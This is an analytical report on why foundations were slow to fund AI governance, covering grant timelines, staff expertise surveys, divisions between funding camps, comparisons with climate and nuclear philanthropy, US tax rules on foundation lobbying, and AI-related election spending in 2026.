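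Most of the early recipients were organisations that funders already knew. Others had to wait for the open call, which Humanity AI (2026) aimed partly at applicants who had not thought they had a role in shaping AI. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Workers' campaigns for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace are eligible. Projects that mainly promote AI tools or teach people to use them are not, nor is research with no community action attached. The call covers three of the pledge's five areas (education, labor and culture) but not democracy or security.

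The press release for Humanity AI's call gives no date for the awards. A rough comparison is the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million People-First AI Fund, which closed applications on July 15, 2026 (*Committing to communities*) and named 163 recipients 78 days later, on October 1 (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That fund mainly helps local nonprofits explore uses of AI, so its selection may be simpler. At that pace, Humanity AI would name its grantees in early January 2027, almost fifteen months after its launch. It could easily take longer. For another competition it ran in 2026, Lever for Change, whose platform hosts the application form, scheduled an administrative review across October and November, before any judging of merit.

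### What changed in AI over the same months

AI capabilities rose quickly while the pooled fund was getting started. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task a model can complete about half the time. Its estimate was a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, only six weeks after Humanity AI's launch. The second estimate had a very wide margin of error, but the direction was clear.

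The rules changed as well. On January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 took effect, requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the ones it considered onerous. Both deadlines passed before the pooled fund announced its first grants.

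This comparison is a little unfair to the fund, because the Center for Democracy and Technology and AI Now already had staff and other donors, and did not need Humanity AI's money to respond to the executive order. A late grant does more damage when the work cannot start without it.

### Model releases, legislatures and new organisations

People in philanthropy seem to measure the pace of AI first by model releases. In *The Ground Is Shifting. Do More Than Take Notes*, Horvath and Moore say that major new models came out every eight to twelve weeks in 2025, though they give no source. They use this figure to criticise organisations that review their own AI policies only every six months. At that rate of release, nine months would cover three to five rounds of new models.

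A nine-month wait for a grant is too long for a test of one particular model, because the company may have replaced the model several times before the testers start. It is also too long for advice on how to use a specific product. The wait matters much less for a team that tests each new model as it arrives, since its methods and staff carry over from one model to the next. It also matters much less for research on legal liability, since a new model rarely settles those questions.

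AI adoption funding depends more directly on the release cycle, since a charity's tool can become outdated as the models improve. The GitLab Foundation funds uses of AI to raise people's incomes. Its chief executive, Ellie Bertani, wrote in Work Shift that its AI fund finds 50 to 100 fundable projects in every cycle and can support roughly 15. Bertani complains that "funding cycles are too long" and blames funders' low tolerance for risk, internal bureaucracy and lack of technical expertise. But those numbers suggest a shortage of money at least as much, since a faster cycle with the same budget would still leave 35 to 85 good projects unfunded each time. The figures also come from a funder arguing for more spending, and they don't show how many governance projects go unfunded.

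Legislatures move more slowly than AI companies, but their deadlines are strict. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29. If an organisation had applied for a grant when the bill appeared and needed nine months to get the money and hire an analyst, the analyst would have started in October, too late to influence the text. The analyst could still have checked whether companies were complying or prepared for the next session. Many state legislatures finish their main business by early summer, which leaves even less time. Federal agencies often allow only 30 to 60 days for public comments on a proposed rule.

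So the slowness of lawmaking only partly justifies slow grants. A nine-month grant process can work for legislation if the foundation pays for expertise before a bill exists, but not if it waits for a bill as evidence that the subject is important. Similarly, a lawsuit may last for years, but an organisation with no lawyers cannot seek an urgent order to stop a harmful system.

Building an organisation takes longest, and nine months is a small part of that time. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded in 2021, was established enough by 2026 to be among Humanity AI's first grantees. Foundations that wanted such a body in 2026 had to back it years earlier. The year they decided to begin mattered much more than a few months saved on paperwork.

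For a new organisation, the length of the grant can matter more than the speed of the decision. Coefficient investigates again before renewing a grant, though sometimes more briefly. If a new group with a one-year grant spends five months hiring and the renewal takes three months, the group has about four months of work to show when the funder starts deciding whether to renew.

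## Why did most foundation boards and staff leave AI governance to others?

Most foundations never got as far as deciding to fund AI governance, so slow paperwork doesn't explain why they stayed out. People in and around philanthropy offer five main explanations: AI fitted no existing program, staff lacked the knowledge to judge proposals, other emergencies took priority, leaders saw AI as a tool to use, and the field's two camps distrusted each other. Each describes something real, but some apply to only a few foundations and others don't fit the timing.

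### AI fitted no existing program

Foundations usually divide their programs by subject, and AI governance falls under several subjects at once. Suppose a research group wants money to develop rules for testing AI systems. The rules might protect patients, job applicants and schoolchildren. If the health program pays for the work from its own budget, much of the benefit goes to people the education and labor programs serve. Each program officer therefore has a reason to leave the grant to a colleague, unless the board sets up a technology program.

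Few boards had done so. *Inspiring Action* (2024), a working paper from Stanford and the nonprofit Project Evident, draws on a survey that included 54 funders. Future of Good's *Funders are receiving more AI proposals* (2025) reports that just under 80% of them had no grantmaking priority for technology, and 70% had no plans to create one in the following year. Funders who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most, so both shares may be higher among foundations in general.

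The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations, interviewed 11 others that had not joined. Its report, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), says that few funders used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programs or strategy, and that most described their subject as democracy. One program manager had seen how AI could spread disinformation and extremism among young immigrants, and asked the foundation's leaders to fund work on it. The manager did not expect to persuade them, because they interpreted the portfolio narrowly and did not want to "dilute" the work or "get side-tracked".

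Foundations that did start funding AI governance usually had one committed person pushing for it. At one foundation, a program manager with a background in computer science argued internally that technology affected everything the foundation cared about. The European AI & Society Fund was looking for new members when it published these findings, so it had an interest in presenting hesitant foundations as persuadable. But the story of the manager who expected to fail would do little to attract members, and the account fits what program officers in the United States say about how little risk they feel free to take.

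Subject boundaries are less rigid than this suggests. Lumina works on education and Mellon on the arts and humanities, yet both joined Humanity AI, which lets members make AI grants within their own subjects. The James Irvine Foundation concentrates on low-wage workers in California. According to Bridgespan (2026), one of its core grantees, the National Domestic Workers Alliance, received money to develop an AI tool called Ask Aya, a grant that a director at the foundation described as "beyond the scope of our normal grantmaking". The grant was for AI adoption rather than governance, but it shows that staff can step outside their program when they want to. Similarly, Packard filed two grants for the same series of AI safety meetings under two different programs.

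Some foundations have begun to examine the problem. In November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, two European funders, Porticus and Laudes Foundation, issued a public call for an analysis of how AI affects their grantmaking programs (Forster and Iyer, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping the World*).

### Staff lacked the knowledge to judge proposals

A program officer has to defend each recommendation to senior staff and often to a board. For an officer who can't tell a sound AI proposal from a weak one, declining or choosing an applicant with a famous name is safer than backing an unknown group. Trustees have the same difficulty. One trustee in the European interviews was interested in AI and had directed some money to two conferences. The foundation was unlikely to go further, because people there saw the field as "too technical" and too far from their expertise.

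Two American surveys have tried to measure this lack of knowledge. Project Evident studied 38 US funders, and *The AI Wave is Here* (Di Troia, 2025) reports that 36% of program officers felt confident judging whether an AI project was technically feasible, while half felt confident judging its ethical impact. Even that half could not agree on what mattered most, apart from data safety.

Future of Good puts the number of funders at 34. All had already made at least one grant to help an organisation use AI, and 88% came from the largest tenth of foundations. The sample also included corporate givers such as Google.org, which can ask their own engineers for help. Confidence among ordinary foundations is therefore probably lower than 36%. But the question was about AI products, such as a tutoring program or a system for predicting homelessness. A program officer deciding whether to fund a study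 of who is liable when an AI system causes damage mainly has to judge a legal argument, and nobody seems to have measured how confident program officers feel about that.

The larger survey comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a research nonprofit. *AI With Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025) reports answers that foundation and nonprofit leaders gave in April and May 2025. The foundations all gave at least $5 million a year. Those that answered had median assets of about $194 million, and a third were community foundations. The nonprofits came from a standing panel chosen to represent American nonprofits with some foundation funding.

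| | Foundation leaders | Nonprofit leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible to answer | 768 | 879 |
| Answered | 215 | 451 |
| Response rate | 28% | 51% |
| Say that none or only a few of their own staff have a solid understanding of AI | 62% | 62% |
| View of how well foundations understand nonprofits' AI work | 84% to 87% say their own staff have limited or no understanding, depending on the topic | About 75% say that none or just a few of their foundation funders understand their needs |

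Other writers have misreported the last row. CEP found that 87% of foundation leaders said their own staff had little or no understanding of grantees' technical capacity to use AI. The share was 84% for both the effectiveness of AI in grantees' work and grantees' ethical concerns. Horvath and Moore instead attribute to CEP a finding that 87% of nonprofits say foundation staff don't understand their AI needs, while 93% of foundation leaders believe they do. That would make foundations badly overconfident, but CEP did not find that 93% of foundation leaders think their staff understand. Nonprofit and foundation leaders largely agree that foundation staff lack this understanding.

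So foundation leaders knew about the gap but had not closed it. Most said their boards never discussed AI or did so only occasionally. Of the nonprofit leaders, 83% said none of their foundation funders had talked to them about using AI.

The low response rate among foundations is less of a concern because those that answered were similar in size, type and region to those that did not. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who cared about AI may still have been more likely to reply. If so, the true level of understanding is lower than the survey found. Omidyar Network and the Kapor Foundation, both members of Humanity AI, helped pay for the survey. A bigger limitation is that the questions about understanding were about grantees' use of AI. A program officer who knows nothing about how a food bank uses chatbots could still assess a proposal on AI and employment law.

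Foundations can also rely on outside expertise. In Project Evident's study, 68% of program officers said they consulted outside experts on AI proposals. The Siegel Family Endowment does this partly by asking well-informed people for an hour of their time, not necessarily paid. One of the European program managers lacked expertise in AI and planned to use contractors. In 2021, Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller were already funding Timnit Gebru's new institute, before all their staff had learned about machine learning.

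The European AI & Society Fund goes further and argues that work on AI's social effects needs the social sciences and humanities, with technical help from consultants if necessary. This seems right for civil rights or labor policy, but it is less convincing for independent testing of AI models, where a funder has to judge whether the tests measure what they are meant to. Lack of technical knowledge may therefore have kept foundations away from testing more than from other governance work.

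### Other emergencies came first

If a foundation keeps its payout fixed, money for a new subject has to come from an existing one. That is hardest when existing grantees are in trouble, and the federal government cut funding for many of them in 2025 and 2026. Many program officers manage dozens of open grants even in a normal year, so an officer whose grantees are losing federal money has little time to learn about AI policy.

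The cuts were severe in global health. The Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*). Disruption to an American AIDS relief program had impeded prevention and treatment in dozens of countries. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said that efficiency gains from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

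Some people in the United States argue that AI distracts charities from their real problems, which are a shortage of money and a hostile political environment. They say that time spent adopting AI takes away from organising, advocacy or direct service. Horvath and Moore, who want charities to use much more AI, say this argument deserves to be taken seriously. But it is an argument against adoption and applies less well to governance, where grants can pay for advocacy itself, such as a civil rights group's challenge to an automated benefits system.

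Funders were giving similar reasons before the federal cuts. In June 2023 the European AI & Society Fund blamed the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and high inflation for squeezing budgets, and said it had to fight to get a "new" issue like AI onto the agenda. Funders may always face some emergency that makes it a bad year to take up a new subject.

The main problem with this explanation is timing. The federal cuts began in 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, and by then most foundations had already passed up several chances to start. A program manager at MacArthur told the European fund in 2023 that American foundations had made a big push on technology and society around 2017. Another push came with the racial justice movement of 2020, when several foundations started funding work on biased AI systems. Since then little had changed, hardly any new funders had joined,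 and the interest in bias was already receding.

Funding for AI also grew during the cuts. Humanity AI launched in October 2025, and the Gates Foundation made its largest AI pledge in September 2026. The foundation had planned to hold its budget at $9 billion a year for five years, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). So it made the pledge within a flat budget while aid programs were collapsing.

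Emergency grants and AI grants also competed for the same money partly because most boards had kept their payout at its usual level.

### Leaders saw AI as a tool

Most foundation leaders probably first encountered generative AI as office software. Questions about office software, such as passwords, privacy and staff training, usually go to the technology department, so the people who decide what the foundation should fund may never discuss AI.

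The CEP survey results fit this account. Foundation leaders' most common concerns about AI were data security and privacy (83%), inaccurate results (77%) and uncertainty about how best to use it (62%), followed by bias (53%) and lack of staff expertise (52%). Of these, only bias is clearly a concern about society as well as the foundation's own operations. In another survey, 81% of foundations were experimenting with AI but only 9% had an advisory group that dealt with both technology and policy (*Grant Makers Don't Understand Nonprofits' A.I. Needs*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). In June 2026 Forster and Iyer were still urging foundations to stop treating AI as an operational tool and ask how it changes the problems they work on.

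A foundation that sees AI as a tool will spend its AI money on helping people use it. The Gates Foundation is the largest example. On September 15, 2026, it pledged $1 billion over two years, with about $400 million for education, $400 million for healthcare, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for data sets in languages that today's AI systems handle badly. The planned tools include one that checks clinicians' reports for symptoms they have overlooked and another that advises farmers on pests and weather. Pollard notes that the foundation focuses less on funding safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits.

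The pledge comes to $500 million a year, five times Humanity AI's average and about 5.6% of the Gates Foundation's budget. The foundation says even its small grant to the Partnership on AI is for measuring adoption.

Bill Gates has made a serious case for these priorities. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), he describes a community health worker in Rwanda who has to decide whether a child's fever is dangerous, often without tests or a doctor. AI on a phone could help with that decision, but companies have little reason to build such a tool for people who can't pay much. The report warns that the market alone would produce AI designed by and for the richest people in the world. This is the standard argument for philanthropy, applied to access to AI. Gates calls the risks of AI real but addresses them in a separate essay, which acknowledges fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks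 and bioterrorism.

The same essay discloses a "potential bias" from Gates's continuing financial ties to the technology industry. The foundation also works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm on parts of the program. A foundation may find it awkward to fund strict oversight of companies whose help it needs, though there is no evidence that this shaped the pledge.

Lucy Bernholz, who directed Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, criticised funding for AI adoption in general more than a year before the Gates pledge. "For the most part, philanthropy is doing the wrong thing right now," she told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in February 2025. She thought foundations should put safety testing ahead of adoption and stop pressing charities to value efficiency over their mission. By October, she was advising foundations and nonprofits to avoid AI platforms altogether.

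That last position is unusual. Weiss interviewed 15 leaders in the sector for *AI Deserves CEO-Level Attention, Now* (2025) and found that almost all wanted foundations and charities to engage with AI. Many also wanted foundations to enter policy debates about it, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to use the tools while arguing for rules. Some charities share Bernholz's complaint about pressure. One nonprofit leader told the CEP researchers, "Don't force the issue," and another said that talk of technology was making it harder to get funding for staff.

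It is less clear that adoption funding took money away from governance. Had the Gates Foundation not pledged its $1 billion to AI tools, the money would probably have gone to vaccines or schools. And most foundations fund neither. In the CEP survey, 90% of foundations gave grantees no support of any kind for using AI. When asked why, a little over a third of this group said grantees had rarely or never requested it, about 30% said it did not fit the foundation, and a quarter had not thought about it or did not know where to begin. (Some adoption money is invisible in these answers, because charities can spend general operating support on AI without telling anyone.)

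Charities that want to build AI tools also say they lack funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding* reports that 84% of nonprofits that already rely on AI name funding for systems, tools and talent as their greatest need. Unlike Bernholz, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a large funder of AI adoption, sees adoption as the neglected side. It says some foundations have announced commitments on AI governance and ethics, while a critical gap remains for nonprofits that are putting AI to work.

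American foundations gave about $300 million to AI programs from 2018 to 2023, according to figures that Smith Arrillaga and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb. A third of it went to governance and policy, or about $17 million a year. The estimate looks incomplete, since Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to Georgetown alone would account for more than half of the $100 million for governance. But if the proportions are roughly right, governance got less than other AI work, and both got very little.

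### The two camps distrusted each other

A foundation that wanted to start funding AI governance found that experts disagreed about whether to prioritise present harms, such as discrimination, or the risk of a catastrophe. A cautious board could reasonably wait for them to agree, and in the meantime each camp developed its own funders, conferences and favourite grantees.

People who focus on present harms point out that those harms have victims now. A faulty facial recognition match can send the wrong person to jail, and researchers can document the error and lawyers can challenge it. People in this camp also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from how they treat workers and collect data. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful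 AI systems. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation and concentration of power already under way.

The other camp points to the scale of the potential harm and the lack of a second chance. Societies usually regulate a technology after accidents have shown what can go wrong, which fails if the first accident is a catastrophe. Discrimination and unsafe working conditions also have laws, agencies and established advocates, whereas in 2015 hardly anyone was working on loss of control over AI. A donor who wants to do the most good with an extra dollar might therefore choose the neglected risk, even if it is less likely.

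Humanity AI's grantees look very different from Coefficient Giving's. Humanity AI's first pooled grants covered democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education, according to the Ford Foundation. Recipients included AI Now, Gebru's institute and TechEquity. Coefficient Giving's best-known grants include those to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the training organisation BlueDot Impact. None of those three appears on Humanity AI's list. BlueDot's 2025 grant alone was more than three times the size of Humanity AI's entire first round of pooled grants.

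There is little direct evidence, however, that funders distrusted one another. Funders with different aims will choose different grantees even if they get on well. Coefficient's governance call excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, as one would expect of a specialised funder. MacArthur's staff have written warily about company leaders who predict disaster, but that doesn't show they are wary of other funders. Few people seem to have moved from established foundations to the grantmaking teams at catastrophic-risk funders, so the two groups may simply not know each other well.

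Some funders support work in both camps. Packard is a member of Humanity AI, but its $450,000 in grants to the Safe AI Forum supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, discuss how to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. That subject clearly belongs to the other camp. The amount is small, slightly less than one of Humanity AI's standard grants.

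Other overlaps between funders began earlier. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI has received grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2024 Omidyar Network also bought a stake in Anthropic, a company whose founders left OpenAI, and said it aimed to help the company keep its ethical commitments. The risks that funders cite partly overlap too. Gates names surveillance and disinformation alongside bioterrorism, and doesn't suggest that a funder must choose between them.

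The biggest weakness of this explanation is that most foundations funded neither camp. A quarrel between AI researchers could put off a board that was close to a decision, but it cannot have had much effect on boards that rarely discussed AI. When the European AI & Society Fund listed the reasons foundations moved slowly, it named institutional or legal obstacles, aversion to risk and a perceived lack of expertise, but not disagreement about AI's risks.

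### Were foundations any faster on climate change and nuclear weapons?

Climate change is a useful comparison because it also affects almost every subject that foundations fund. In 1988 the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Three years later MacArthur, Rockefeller and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Energy Foundation to promote cleaner energy. So a few large funders acted early, as they did with AI.

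Most of the others took decades. ClimateWorks, which tracks this funding, estimates that foundations gave about $900 million to reduce emissions in 2015 and more than $3 billion in 2021. Even then, less than 2% of the world's philanthropic giving, by individuals and foundations together, went to reducing emissions. The share for AI governance is smaller, probably well below 0.6% of American foundation giving. But ChatGPT is four years old, and four years after Hansen's testimony foundations were spending very little on climate. By that standard, the response to AI has not been unusually slow.

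Comparison with the climate record makes some explanations for the AI delay look stronger than others. Subject boundaries and unfamiliar science were obstacles in both cases, whereas mistaking AI for office software and the federal cuts of 2025 can help explain only the AI delay. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because AI has changed much more in four years than the climate did between 1988 and 1992.

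In nuclear policy, by contrast, foundations built a field and then its largest funder left. MacArthur began supporting work on peace and security in the 1980s and became the biggest foundation funder of nuclear policy. It had a program, specialist staff and grantees with decades of experience. In 2021 it announced that it would wind the program down, after an outside evaluation found little prospect of reaching the main goal, which concerned the materials used to make nuclear weapons, on schedule. Russia invaded Ukraine during the wind-down, and fears of nuclear war returned to the news.

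None of the five explanations accounts for MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy. A more likely cause is that prevention is hard to measure. If nuclear policy work succeeds, no disaster occurs, and a board that wants visible progress will find more of it elsewhere. AI governance has the same problem, especially work on catastrophic risks. This is only one foundation's decision, and MacArthur clearly hasn't given up on prevention, since it has gone on to become one of the most active established foundations on AI. But its exit suggests that a foundation can have the right program and experts and still decide to stop funding a field.

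### Which explanations have the best evidence?

Subject boundaries are the explanation with the strongest evidence. Funders describe the problem themselves, most of those surveyed had no technology program, and the same thing happened with climate change. The explanation also fits the whole period since 2015. It is compatible with the CEP survey, in which Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found only weak links between the subjects a foundation funds and how its leaders think about AI. The links should be stronger if the trouble were that some subjects are far removed from technology, but a health funder and an arts funder can both lack anyone whose job is AI.

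Lack of knowledge ranks second among the explanations. It has the strongest quantitative evidence, but that evidence measures confidence about AI tools more than about governance, and outside experts can fill much of the gap. The lack of knowledge may also result partly from how programs are organised, since a foundation with no technology program has little reason to hire anyone who understands technology.

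I would rank the tool explanation third at best, because it fits the Gates Foundation well but explains little about the 90% of foundations that support no adoption. The emergencies probably slowed growth in 2025 and 2026, but they came too late to explain why so few foundations had started earlier. I would rank the split between the camps last, because it helps explain which organisations got money from whom but does much less to explain why most foundations gave nothing.

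Fondation de France offers a small test of this ranking. By 2023, this umbrella body for more than 900 foundations planned to make digital transformation one of three main challenges in its five-year strategy, which would make someone responsible for the subject. It had identified around 23 member foundations and funds, less than 3% of the total, that already worked on the subject or could contribute. The strategy was taking time to develop because the foundation had trouble finding qualified staff.

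## What do the law and political pressure keep foundations from funding?

US law imposes a penalty tax on money that private foundations spend on lobbying on specific legislation or influencing elections. They can still fund most AI governance work, including research, testing, lawsuits and comments on agency rules. Boards can be more cautious than the law requires, and since 2025 the federal government has given them new reasons to worry.

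### What the tax code penalises

Section 4945 of the tax code, which dates from 1969, taxes private foundations on "taxable expenditures". According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, these include attempts to influence legislation or the outcome of a specific election, and voter registration drives that fail certain conditions. A foundation that makes such a payment owes 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, up to $10,000. The foundation must then correct the mistake, for instance by trying to recover the money, or it owes a further 100%.

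Tax Notes' *Foundation Taxed for Funding Political Radio Spots* covers a dispute over short radio messages that a foundation paid for between 1997 and 2000. Judging by the tax figures, the messages cost about $639,000. The initial tax on the foundation was about $64,000, at half today's rate, and the further tax would have equalled the full cost of the messages.

A foundation can also lose its tax exemption for taking part in an election, according to Exponent Philanthropy's *What are private foundation taxable expenditures*. So it can't give to a candidate who promises AI rules, or to a group that exists to elect one, but it can pay for a neutral forum where all the candidates answer questions about AI.

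The IRS (2004) told a charity in a letter that a foundation lobbies if it tells legislators or their staff what it thinks of a specific bill, or if it gives the public its view of the bill and urges people to act. Trying to influence an agency's regulations is not lobbying, because agencies are not legislatures. A foundation can therefore pay a group to comment on a draft federal rule about AI, or to press officials to change it. Lawsuits are not lobbying either, because courts are not legislatures.

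Ballot measures count as legislation. The Treasury regulation *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) treats a bumper sticker urging a "no" vote on a proposition as lobbying. A foundation would owe tax if it paid for similar advertisements about a local vote on a data center.

The law makes a generous exception for nonpartisan analysis. A study can recommend a pending bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one of the regulation's examples, a study qualifies even though it calls a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it and names undecided senators. It would no longer qualify if it told readers to write to those senators. In another example, a foundation's pair of broadcasts fails the test because the program in favor of pesticide laws airs at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the one against them airs at 7 a.m.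 on a Sunday.

A foundation can also give a legislative committee its opinion of a bill if the committee asks in writing, but a request from a single senator is not enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a public charity wants its state to require independent tests of AI hiring tools. It plans to spend $200,000 a year on the project, with $180,000 for research and public meetings and $20,000 for persuading legislators to pass a bill. These sums match an example in the regulation.

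| What the foundation gives | Amount taxed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 in general operating support | None | The charity chooses how to spend it |
| $150,000 for the project | None | The grant is below the $180,000 budgeted for work other than lobbying |
| $200,000 for the project | $20,000 | The grant exceeds that budget by $20,000 |
| $150,000 for the project, with an instruction to spend $20,000 of it on a lobbyist | $20,000 | The foundation has earmarked money for lobbying |
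| $100,000 for the project, while another foundation gives the same | None | Each foundation counts only its own grants |

In the two taxed cases, the foundation would owe $4,000 at first and another $20,000 if it did not correct the mistake.

General operating support gives the charity the most freedom. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, the charity can tell the foundation in advance that it lobbies, and later spend the grant on lobbying, without making the foundation liable. For project grants, the IRS's *Specific project grants* sets out the two conditions used in the table. The grant must not be earmarked for lobbying, and each foundation's total must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. The two foundations in the last row can together cover the whole project, including the lobbying, because the IRS's 2004 letter confirms that a foundation need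 not concern itself with the charity's other sources of money.

The foundation does have to pay attention to how the charity spends the money. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment of $40,000, because it had no reason to doubt the budget. If it makes a second payment of $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment becomes taxable.

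The charity also has its own lobbying limit. If it chooses to have the IRS measure its lobbying by spending, it can devote up to 20% of its first $500,000 of spending to lobbying and a smaller share of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity with a $500,000 budget could therefore spend $100,000 a year lobbying on a state bill, and all of that money could come from foundations' general support.

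The result would be different if the group were a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation that can lobby without a fixed limit. A foundation can support such a group's research, but it must monitor the grant and forbid the group from using it for lobbying.

### Stricter terms than the law requires

Some foundations put the same ban in their agreements with public charities, where the law doesn't require it. The law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations* explains that a foundation may sometimes want an outright ban, but in other cases it need only state that it has not earmarked the money for lobbying. The difference matters to a small group. In the worked example, a ban attached to the $200,000 of general support would force the charity to find another donor for its work with legislators.

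We don't know how common such bans are in AI grants. A lawyer whose job is to keep the foundation out of trouble has little reason to argue for the looser wording, especially when the official guidance is guarded. The IRS ended its 2004 letter by warning that it was not a ruling and that nobody could rely on it as one.

Still, these rules are more than fifty years old and also apply to foundations that fund work on health or climate. They can't explain why a foundation has no AI governance program, though they may be why it prefers to fund think tanks over campaigns.

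### Britain and Germany

British charity law treats private foundations like other charities and does not tax their lobbying separately. A charitable foundation in England can campaign for a change in the law, or fund others to do so, if this serves its charitable purpose and does not become its only reason for existing, but it can't support a party or candidate. Campaigners, including charities, must also register with the Electoral Commission if they spend more than £10,000 on regulated activity before a general election. Some British donors avoid the charity rules. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, for example, is a tax-paying company rather than a charity, so it can fund political campaigns.

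German law is less permissive. In 2019 Germany's highest tax court ruled against Attac, a network critical of globalization, holding that influencing political opinion in favor of one's own positions is not a charitable purpose in itself. A grantee whose main work is campaigning could therefore lose its charitable status, so German foundations have to be careful about funding one. They might hesitate to support a group campaigning on an AI bill, even though an English foundation could pay for the campaign directly.

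### What companies and wealthy individuals can do

AI companies can hire as many lobbyists as they like. They and their executives can also give unlimited sums to 501(c)(4) groups and to super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but 501(c)(4) groups generally do not have to.

Two networks dominated AI-related political money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

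Public First shows how the legal forms can be combined. Its central organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026 and had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, since a gift for other work frees other donors' money for elections.

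*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races by November 6. The industry side spent $27.9 million. The side that favors regulation spent the other $44.4 million, or 61%, through Public First, its allies and two newer groups that set out to defeat candidates close to the AI industry. One of the newer groups, Guardrails Alliance, has union members and AI safety researchers among its backers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Stan cites a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

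Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, more than $180 million. The figure covers donations from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, including money those groups had not spent. It also combines donations to both sides of the debate over regulation, so it does not measure opposition alone.

A private foundation could not have given any of the $72.3 million without breaking the election rules. The sum is not far below the average of $100 million a year that Humanity AI's ten members have together promised for all their AI work.

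### Did the election money work?

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Most of its wins came in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

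The groups that favor regulation did better, but the Democratic wave explains much of their success. Public First backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The two newer groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. Gage warns that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave.

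The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District is a slightly better test, because both leading candidates belonged to the same party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation.

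In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He expects legislators to fear the industry's super PACs less after the election, which could make strong AI laws easier to pass.

The industry's clearest defeat came in local ballot measures, where voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 cases across ten states. Foundations could not have paid for those campaigns without owing tax, but they could have funded a balanced study of how a data center affects a town's electricity bills and water supply.

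### Threats, investigations and a failed tax

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have raised the tax on foundations' investment income from the current 1.39% to 5% for foundations with at least $250 million in assets and 10% for those with $5 billion or more. If MacArthur's $9.2 billion earned a taxable 7% in a year, the foundation's tax would have risen from about $9 million to about $64 million. The increase of about $55 million is more than half of what all ten Humanity AI members together promised to spend in an average year. The Senate removed the tax increase before President Trump signed the bill into law in July.

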